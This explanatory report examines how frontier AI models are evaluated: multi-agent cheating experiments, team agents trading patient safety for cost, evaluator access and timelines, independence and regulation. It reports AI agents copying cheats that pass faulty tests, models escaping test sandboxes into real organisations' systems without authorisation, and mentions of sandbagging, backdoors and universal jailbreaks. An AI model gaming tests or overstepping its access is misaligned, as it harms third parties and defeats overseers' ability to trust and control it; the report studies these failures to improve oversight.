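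When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a shared record that showed their teammates' code and labelled each submission "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The label seems to have worked partly as permission. When Vaid told lone agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else do it. But a cheat also shows other agents a method that works, so rejecting it gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Cheating could therefore spread even if a developer's monitor catches almost every cheat.

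Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

Models also differ in how they respond to cheats they see. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That is a good result, but it covers only one model in one setting. Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

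Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results can't show how often cheating would start or spread in a real company. They do show that testing an agent alone can understate a model's cheating rate more than tenfold.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied a less obvious failure by comparing a single agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

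The researchers chose these goals so that no software could meet both. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would cost:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

Software that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients, so it would miss at least half the cases. The agents had to decide how to balance safety against cost.

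Teams usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to limit misinformation while attracting many views. On this task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An evaluator who tested teams only on the recommender would have badly underestimated the problem with Mythos Preview.

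To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely to try the finished software on real data, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. Each programmer tended to stick to its own part of the job, which is reasonable for an agent trained to follow instructions, but it meant that none of them took responsibility for the whole. The evidence for this explanation was weaker on the recommender task.

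Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write a safety specification for the whole team.

When instructions demand both low cost and safety, a team of agents that favours cost is not clearly disobeying them. Srinivasan and colleagues treated the single agent's choice as the right one, which is debatable, and they tested only Claude models. But an evaluator trying to predict a team's behaviour needs to know only that it differs from the single agent's, not which choice is better.

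Agents can also be more capable in groups. Srinivasan and colleagues cite earlier work in which teams of agents exploited real software flaws substantially more often than single agents did. In another study they cite, attackers combined individually safe models to do harmful tasks that neither could do reliably alone. An inability argument based on tests of one agent may therefore fail once someone runs several together.

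Evaluators can't test every possible team of agents, but they could at least test the ones the developer sells or uses internally. Vaid recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during tests.

### Harm before release

Testing a model before release does little good if the model causes harm before it is released. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts that in July 2026, several OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the intrusion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government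 agencies, with minimal real-world impact in the cases found so far.

Anthropic has also found four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking evaluations built by the same outside partner. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

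Outside evaluation can cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent, because an accident is more dangerous when a model has realistic tools and no safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute paused its riskiest hacking evaluations after agents with internet access acted against real people. It resumed most of its work around the start of October, after adding tighter internet controls and live monitoring. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these changes.

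The AI Security Institute now thinks that risks are emerging earlier, during AI development, and that progress has outpaced several practices for managing them. Barnett and Thiergart had gone further in 2024, arguing that training a powerful model whose aims conflict with its developer's, or using it inside the company, could lead to a catastrophic loss of control before anyone decided whether to release it. The 2026 incidents were far less serious, but no test at release could have prevented them.

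### Changes after the test

Evaluators test one version of a model, and developers often keep changing it afterwards. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, mostly to its personality and helpfulness. The April 2025 update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model sycophantic, and it concluded that it should not treat any launch as small.

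Minor updates can add up to a substantial risk. If each of five updates had an independent 2% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 10% (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096). But outside evaluators tend to concentrate on major releases. In its first year, AISI focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best available, which was a sensible use of limited staff. An update that mainly changed a model's manner would have fallen outside that focus.

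A developer can also change how a model behaves without retraining it. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy within hours by editing the system prompt, and a careless edit could presumably do harm just as quickly. New tools can let a model take actions when before it could only answer questions. Outsiders also change what a model can do, because they keep building better harnesses.

Claims about safeguards can go out of date especially fast. According to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, the AI Security Institute found "universal jailbreaks", which bypass a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in every frontier model it tested. Some newer models took much more time and expertise to jailbreak. Evaluators can therefore usefully report how hard a model was to jailbreak, but a report that nobody has done it may not stay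 true for long.

A full evaluation after every change would be slow and expensive. A more practical approach is to run a short set of tests on every update and choose further tests based on which claims the change puts in doubt.

| Change | Claims it puts in doubt | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Capabilities, behaviour and safeguards | A full evaluation if the short tests give different results, if the training covered a hazardous subject, or if many small updates have built up |
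| New tools, or a new way to run agents in groups | Capabilities and behaviour | Repeat the agent tests in the new set-up before launch |
| A better harness from outsiders | Capabilities | Test again if it clearly improves the model's results on ordinary tasks |
| Fine-tuning by customers | Capabilities, behaviour and safeguards | Test fine-tuned versions before offering the service |
| A new jailbreak | Safeguards | Fix the weakness and test the safeguards again |
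| Release of the weights | Anything that relies on safeguards or on withdrawing the model | Run worst-case tests before release |

A new jailbreak doesn't usually call for new capability tests, and it makes little difference to an argument that the model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. But if the case for safety depends on safeguards, the developer needs to act immediately. Attacks also get easier over time, which is a reason to repeat some tests on a schedule even when the model hasn't changed.

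Released weights are the hardest case, because a developer can't recall them if a later test goes badly. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of safeguards for irreversible releases among ten gaps in regulation. Experience with closed models can give some warning. The AI Security Institute found that open models still trail closed ones at hacking, so developers of open models have a little time to add hazards discovered in closed models to their own tests.

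### Catching what the tests miss

Open-ended red teaming, in which specialists explore a model without a fixed set of tasks, is the most direct remedy for an incomplete list. The specialists can follow up anything odd, including problems nobody has thought to measure. But if they find nothing, they can't say what share of the possible hazards they covered, so their search provides no failure rate and only modest reassurance.

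Red teaming also helps only if someone acts on the results. OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong with GPT-4o, but the company gave more weight to user ratings. It has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when the metrics look good. This will probably delay some harmless updates, but a short delay is worth accepting when hundreds of millions of people use the product. Commercial pressure will still make it tempting to overrule vague doubts again.

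Staged release limits the damage from an unknown fault by giving a model to a small group first. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest abilities in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Staged release can give defenders time to prepare before a model is widely available, but it is less useful for discovering how criminals would misuse the model, because trusted testers are unlikely to use it as criminals would.

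A small first stage will also miss many rare faults. GPT-4o's trial missed even a common one because OpenAI was measuring the wrong thing. Staged release works best when the developer looks for specific warning signs, runs each stage long enough to see them, and can reverse the release quickly.

Incident reporting lets one developer learn from another's failures, much as drug regulators learn from side effects reported after approval. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to review its own tests, and in that review Anthropic found three of its four intrusions. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect such incidents to become more frequent and consequential. They see California's law on advanced AI partly as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but say the state still needs to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

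Companies can report only the failures they notice. Anthropic's fourth intrusion happened in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the relevant ones, which staff found while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. A legal deadline for reporting would have made little difference in those seven months, because nobody knew about the intrusion. Regular searches and requests for records from outsiders would have helped more.

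Of these remedies, only tests during training could catch a dangerous ability before the model is finished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI would like this documentation to eventually become a full safety case, but acknowledges that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

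Such tests are also hard to time, because a model could gain a dangerous ability between two of them without warning. Testing more often reduces this risk but leaves less time for each test. Outside evaluators who get ten business days with a nearly finished model could hardly keep up with one that changes every day. The developer could run automated tests throughout training while outsiders check its methods and repeat a sample of the tests. These tests would need secure isolation, since even an unfinished model may be able to cause harm.

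## Who evaluates, with what access, and under which rules

The developer sets the terms of an outside evaluation, such as a window of ten business days. It also chooses which version of the model the evaluators test, which documents they read and, in many cases, which of their findings become public. Each of these choices rules out some conclusions, however skilled the evaluators are.

### What evaluators can see

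Charnock and colleagues divide what a developer can offer evaluators into access to the model, information about it, and time. The most limited model access is "black-box", in which evaluators send prompts and read the replies. The developer may also offer a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or let evaluators switch the filters on and off to measure how much protection they add. If evaluators can also read the model's reasoning, they have a better chance of telling whether it lacked the skill, declined the task or deliberately underperformed.

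Evaluators with "grey-box" access can fine-tune a model on their own data and see the probability it assigned to each word. If the model has a 0.1% chance of writing a particular harmful sentence, they can calculate that from the word probabilities instead of collecting thousands of replies.

"White-box" access lets evaluators read and change all of a model's internal activity and train it towards any objective they choose. They need this access to suppress the model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. The developer can provide it without handing over the weights by having evaluators work through a controlled interface or at the company's offices.

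The paper defines three levels, AL1 to AL3, that combine these kinds of access with information and time. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and replies, visible reasoning, versions without refusals or filters | The system prompt, an outline of the training data, a description of the safeguards, brief statements about the company's own tests | At least 20 business days | The model can do at least what it did in the test, and a basic search found these weaknesses |
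| AL2 | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, the filters' responses | How the company ran its own tests, and the settings for tools | At least 20 business days | The model failed even after training on the task, and the safeguards withstood a targeted attack |
| AL3 | Internal activity, training towards any objective, the filters themselves | Full internal test reports, details of the training data | More than 20 business days | A thorough search found no hidden ability, and the company's reported results hold up |

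Charnock and colleagues think AL1 may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. They suggest AL2 for a large jump in capability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the results. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers, since several companies have already offered parts of it. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the case for AL3 is based on research with open models.

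Real evaluations don't fit these levels neatly. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR could query the model and read its reasoning for ten business days, half the time AL1 requires. But Anthropic also provided benchmark scores and a staff interview, which go beyond the brief statements that AL1 includes. A single level would hide both facts, so evaluators would do better to report each kind of access separately.

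More of one kind of access can't always make up for less of another. For example, a model may have a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. Charnock and colleagues expect backdoors to be very hard to find with prompts alone, even for someone who has read all the training data. Extra information is also of little use to evaluators who don't have time to read it.

METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic is an extreme example of uneven access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from company records and interviews and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. The records let METR estimate how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, which it could not have learned by prompting them. But it had to rely on Anthropic's own measurements of what the unreleased models could do.

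METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concerns the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are misaligned. For the report, each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning.

Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and an evaluator could misuse a version without refusals or leak the details of a weakness. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues argue that precautions such as temporary accounts, activity logs, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms would probably reduce these risks enough. Other industries already rely on such precautions, but an intruder can't copy their products in full and run them elsewhere, as one could with a model's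 weights. The argument is therefore strongest for access that keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

Even a small disclosure from a developer can sometimes help an evaluator. In 2025, OpenAI formally assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A yes-or-no answer like this reveals almost nothing to competitors, and a false one would be a clear lie that someone could later expose. Such an assurance doesn't help if the company's own tests have the same flaws as the evaluator's.

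### How long they have

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collects the periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model compiled the list and the author checked samples of it, so individual entries may contain mistakes. The table gives some of these periods, and adds METR's two evaluations from September 2026.

| Model | Evaluator | Time |
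|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days |

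None of these evaluations lasted 20 business days, the period that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls appropriate for most risks and methods. The evaluation of GPT-5 came closest, because METR first received a version four weeks before release. Many developers don't disclose the evaluation period, so the table can't show what is typical.

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build a harness for the model or repeat tests that went wrong. They have to use the tests they already have, many of which the best models now pass.

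Lack of time also contributed to Apollo Research's decision not to assess Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo would have had to develop new experiments to interpret the model's behaviour, which it expected to take significant time. Under voluntary arrangements, an evaluator can't require the developer to delay a release until it has reached a verdict.

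Even the European period is too short to gather some of the best evidence. The novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial worked for eight weeks, or about 40 business days, not counting recruitment and analysis. No developer has disclosed an access period long enough for such a trial. Evaluators can run the trial on an earlier model and argue that the new model is similar, but that argument gets weaker with each release.

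Longer access also gives the developer more time to change the model, so the version tested may differ from the one released. A sensible compromise is to start the slow tests on an early version and run the quick tests on both the early and final versions. SecureBio did part of this when it tested two versions of GPT-5.5. If the quick tests give different results for the two versions, the slow tests' results no longer support a claim about the released model.

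### Who pays, and who can change the text

Three pieces of METR's work on Anthropic from autumn 2026 gave the company different rights over what METR published.

| Publication | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, 1 September | The model for ten business days, plus information from the company | To review and edit the text | It reviewed the text, and METR approved the final version |
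| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, 20 October | The company's internal risk report | To veto the review or redact any part | It redacted nothing and suggested minor changes |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, 5 November | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | To redact non-public information | It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

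METR took no payment for the September summary or the November assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that Anthropic supplied free tokens for the November work, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Free tokens are a much weaker financial tie than the fee a manufacturer pays a notified body in Europe.

But an unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer, because it can't test an unreleased model without an invitation. It might soften its criticism in order to be invited back. One case suggests that METR does not. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk,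 partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR far deeper access than before. That is reassuring about these two organisations, but a smaller or less well-known evaluator might have more to lose.

Anthropic's right to veto the October review matters even though the company did not use it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they changed none of their conclusions when the company reviewed the text. Readers can therefore trust that it reflects what METR thought, but they can't draw conclusions from a set of such reviews unless they know how many the company blocked. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, five of which are critical, and a developer vetoes four of the critical ones. The public then sees five favourable reviews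 and one critical one, all of them honest. A rule that evaluators may always disclose a veto would solve most of this problem.

The October review was also relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's own report, according to Jurkovic and colleagues. Reviewers who see only a company's report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't discover evidence the company left out.

METR spent eleven weeks on the November assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Its staff held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training, computing power and staff numbers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

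METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Most, but not all, of the team agreed, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, scores on this index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

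METR attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that a faster increase in computing power did not explain the change. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Staff who write code 12 times faster can still have to wait for training runs to finish.

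Cotra explains that a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. That threshold of 2 lies well inside METR's range. Whether a model crosses it also depends on which earlier period serves as the baseline, since a slow stretch before late 2025 would make the later speed-up look larger.

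Access to internal documents affected what METR could conclude. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. Someone who had read only the public version would have had much less reason to conclude, as METR did, that the July models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

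The redactions limit how far readers can check the assessment. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing. But METR says they still have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets the published argument as only what METR was allowed to say, and thinks its full case is stronger. That may be right, but METR considered much of the hidden evidence ambiguous, so seeing it would not necessarily make the conclusion more certain.

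In November, Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish operations, refused on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

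Byrne's request answers Anthropic's stated objection fairly well, since MPs do not build AI models and a confidential copy would not inform competitors unless it leaked. But the committee would probably need technical advisers to judge the evidence. A second evaluator with the same access as METR would be a more useful check, because it could tell whether METR's interpretation was the only reasonable one.

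### Evaluators inside the company

METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were an early form of embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. Embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the people who make them. This could reveal problems that arise long before a release, including the dangers of models the company uses internally, and would give evaluators time to design tests for a particular model.

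Anthropic announced its first such partnership on 18 September 2026, with the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a team, led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty, that will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and talking to Hugging Face.

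Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, criticizes the Accenture arrangement because Anthropic will pay for the work directly and Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore has reason to avoid a damaging verdict, which could end its contract and cast doubt on a product its business relies on.

Anthropic said in its announcement that it would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or from governments, but neither source exists yet, so Anthropic is paying for Accenture's evaluation. This is a reasonable defence of starting now, because waiting for a fund might mean years without any embedded evaluators, but it does not make Accenture independent in the meantime. Accenture's reliance on Claude Code would also remain a problem whoever paid for the evaluation.

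Anthropic's October criteria require that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing this contract, so Anthropic could argue that Accenture meets the financial test. The case is weaker for Faculty, whose evaluation work may depend heavily on one client. METR meets the criteria more easily because it is unpaid and has no comparable business with Anthropic, but it has far fewer people.

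Embedded evaluators may also lose some independence by working alongside the staff they assess. They may come to share the staff's assumptions, as Boeing employees could when they acted for the aviation regulator. Rotating the evaluators and having a second organisation review their conclusions would help.

Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Each contract therefore sets the most important terms. An evaluator who can read everything but needs permission to publish may be able to tell the public little of what it learns, and the November redactions show that this can happen even when the company and the evaluator are on good terms.

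### What the rules require

Most outside testing of AI models is still voluntary. The table lists the main European and American rules by date. "Binding" means a company within the rule's scope must comply even if it hasn't agreed to the rule.

| Rule | What it requires of outside testing | Legal effect | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluations for models with systemic risk, with exceptions | Voluntary, but signatories use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act | July 2025 |
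| California's SB 53 | Disclosure of how far outside evaluators took part, but no test | Binding | In force since January 2026 |
| US testing agreements | Government tests on agreed terms | Covers only the companies that agreed | May 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | A classified benchmark for hacking ability | Directs federal agencies | 2026 |
| US voluntary framework | Tests for hacking ability before release | Voluntary | August 2026 |
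| New York's RAISE Act | No independent audit; safety frameworks and incident reports | Binding, with fines | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large developers | Binding | In force from the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |

The European Code has the most extensive provisions for testing individual models. Under it, developers should bring in qualified independent evaluators for models that could cause large-scale harm. A developer can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The first exception saves effort on small updates, but it has the same weakness as approving medical devices because they resemble older ones.

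The Code also requires "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum that signatories must provide, partly because the Code separately calls for outsiders studying a model after release to have access to the versions with the fewest safeguards and to those versions' reasoning. They acknowledge that others could interpret the text differently. If their reading is right, the ten business days that METR had with Opus 5.5 would fall short of what is appropriate under the Code for most evaluations, although METR's work was only one part of the company's testing.

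The American state laws concentrate on what companies disclose. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers and sets a 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. When these developers release a new model, they must also describe what role outside evaluators played in assessing catastrophic risks. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. The disclosure still has some value, because customers and journalists can see which companies avoid outside scrutiny.

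The RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, they must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is little money for companies this large, so the law's influence probably depends more on publicity than on the fines.

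The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. An annual audit checks the company, and its timing doesn't follow model releases. METR evaluated four Anthropic models between June and September 2026, so an auditor who came once a year could arrive after several models had been released and replaced. The audits may still show whether a company does the testing it promises, which a test of one model can't.

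The federal government relies on developers' cooperation to test models, under its agreements of May 2026 and its framework of August 2026. Executive Order 14409 provides for a classified benchmark to measure how well models can hack. Keeping the benchmark secret stops developers from training their models on the questions and attackers from learning from them. But people without clearance can't judge how hard the tasks are or what a good result means, so if a company announced that it had done well, the public would have to trust both the company and the government.

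By signing the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, companies also made a broader pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic cites this pledge as part of the background to its work with METR. The pledge gives companies a reason to invite outsiders in, but companies still choose the evaluators and negotiate the terms with them.

Britain has no equivalent law and depends on good relations with developers. *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a written exchange in Parliament, gave the government's position on 3 December that the AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before their deployment. The institute doesn't get to test all of them. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. Because the institute is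 publicly funded, it doesn't depend on developers' fees, but this funding doesn't guarantee access to their models.

The US government has also asked to test models before the British institute does. The order matters when the period before release is short. If a developer allows ten business days and the Americans use the first five, the British institute has five left, unless the developer delays the release or lets both test at once. An American test could also cover fewer risks, because the federal framework deals only with hacking, while the British institute also tests for biological and chemical dangers. But two governments that test separately are less likely to make the same mistake, if each has enough time.

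Some British MPs doubt that voluntary testing is enough. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (2026) asked the AI minister whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient and how confident the government was in developers' pre-release tests. In its answer to Reed in December, the government mentioned no new powers to require testing, but promised that the institute would publish details of new international technical standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami.

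Under these rules, no authority certifies that an AI model is safe. A California disclosure describes who tested a model, and an Illinois audit will assess a company. A government test may produce a warning or a list of weaknesses to fix. In Europe, signing the Code helps a developer show that it has followed the required process, and the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model that breaks the AI Act. In each case, the developer first decides whether to release the model.

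Evaluators have been careful about calling their work auditing. An early post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explains that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. METR's access has grown enormously since then, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, still thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature given the state of the science. Companies rarely make claims about the risk of losing control of AI that are precise enough for an outsider to confirm or refute. If a law required certificates now, evaluators would therefore have to decide what the certificates should state.

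## What a defensible certificate would say

A certificate for an AI model has to be specific enough for someone to prove it wrong. "Model X is safe" fails because nobody can tell which uses, users or dates it covers. Evaluators can be more specific because they know what they tested and how.

### The parts of a checkable statement

OpenAI's recommendations of May 2026 are a good starting point. Evaluators should first state whether their claim concerns a capability, a safeguard or a comparison. They should then describe the tasks, the system they tested (including its tools, harness and safeguards) and the budget in tokens, attempts, elapsed time and cost. They should also explain how they tried to draw out the model's best performance, how they checked for problems such as cheating, refusals and sandbagging, and how any confirmed cases changed the score.

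An evaluator might want to add an expiry date to this list. The operator of a British nuclear plant has to state how long its safety case is valid and under what limits and conditions, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022). Brundage and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI, which they call live certification. Each certificate would name the model version, the safety settings and the way users reach the model. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would lose its status until someone had reviewed the change. There is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a review, so for now evaluators would have to write their own conditions.

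A statement should also list what the evaluators did not test, and why. Without the reason, readers can't tell whether a missing test was irrelevant, too expensive or forbidden by the developer. AEF-1, a standard recommended by the AI Evaluator Forum, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. It also covers limits on their access and on what they may publish. OpenAI's list omits these terms, although OpenAI has separately published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators.

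Finally, a claim about misuse needs to state the attacker's skills, money and time. OpenAI asks for this in tests of safeguards, but it is just as useful in tests of capability. In its recommendations, OpenAI doesn't try to settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, so evaluators have less guidance for claims about a model's behaviour.

### An invented example

Suppose Evaluator Y tests the hacking ability of Model X. In each of 40 tasks, the model has to break into a simulated company network and copy a marked file. Evaluator Y runs each task ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and the model never completes a task. However, it completes 20% of the steps on average with 10 million tokens, 30% with 32 million and 40% with 100 million, so its partial scores are still rising.

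Evaluator Y tested only one kind of attack with one harness, and the scores were rising, so a larger budget might have produced a success. It would be overclaiming if it wrote, "Independent testing has confirmed that Model X cannot carry out cyberattacks."

An evaluator could also write something empty, such as "We found no conclusive evidence of dangerous capabilities, but Model X may still pose risks." This would be equally true after an afternoon or a year of testing, and it would not help a developer decide which safeguards the model needs.

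To write something better, Evaluator Y has to handle the numbers carefully. The rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.75% for 400 independent runs, but runs of the same task are not independent. It is safer to treat the ten runs of each task as one trial of an attacker who makes ten attempts. That gives 40 trials without a success, and the 95% upper limit on such an attacker's chance of success is:

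1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.07

The left-hand column of the table contains a defensible statement, and the right-hand column justifies each part.

| Statement | Justification |
|---|---|
| Evaluator Y tested version 4.1 of Model X from 1 to 26 March 2027, with its refusals and filters turned off. | Another version might do better. With the safeguards off, a failure is better evidence that the model lacks the ability. |
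| The model did not complete any of 40 tasks that involved breaking into a simulated company network and copying a marked file. | "Did not" reports what happened, while "cannot" would cover every possible attempt. The description stops readers from applying the result to other crimes, such as phishing. |
| Evaluator Y chose the tasks at random from a private pool of 400 and ran each one ten times. | The 7% limit depends on random selection. Keeping the pool private makes it unlikely that the model had seen the answers. |
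| Each run used version 3 of Evaluator Y's harness and up to 100 million tokens. | Another team can repeat the test, and readers know that the result doesn't cover a better harness or a larger budget. |
| Partial scores were still rising at that limit, so a larger budget might produce a success. | Readers might otherwise take the result as the most the model can do. |
| Staff read 80 of the 400 transcripts and found no refusals, cheating or broken tasks. The model mentioned being tested in 12 of the 80. | Refusals and broken tasks would make the model look weaker than it is, and cheating could inflate its partial scores. The last figure helps readers judge the risk of sandbagging, which these checks can't rule out. |
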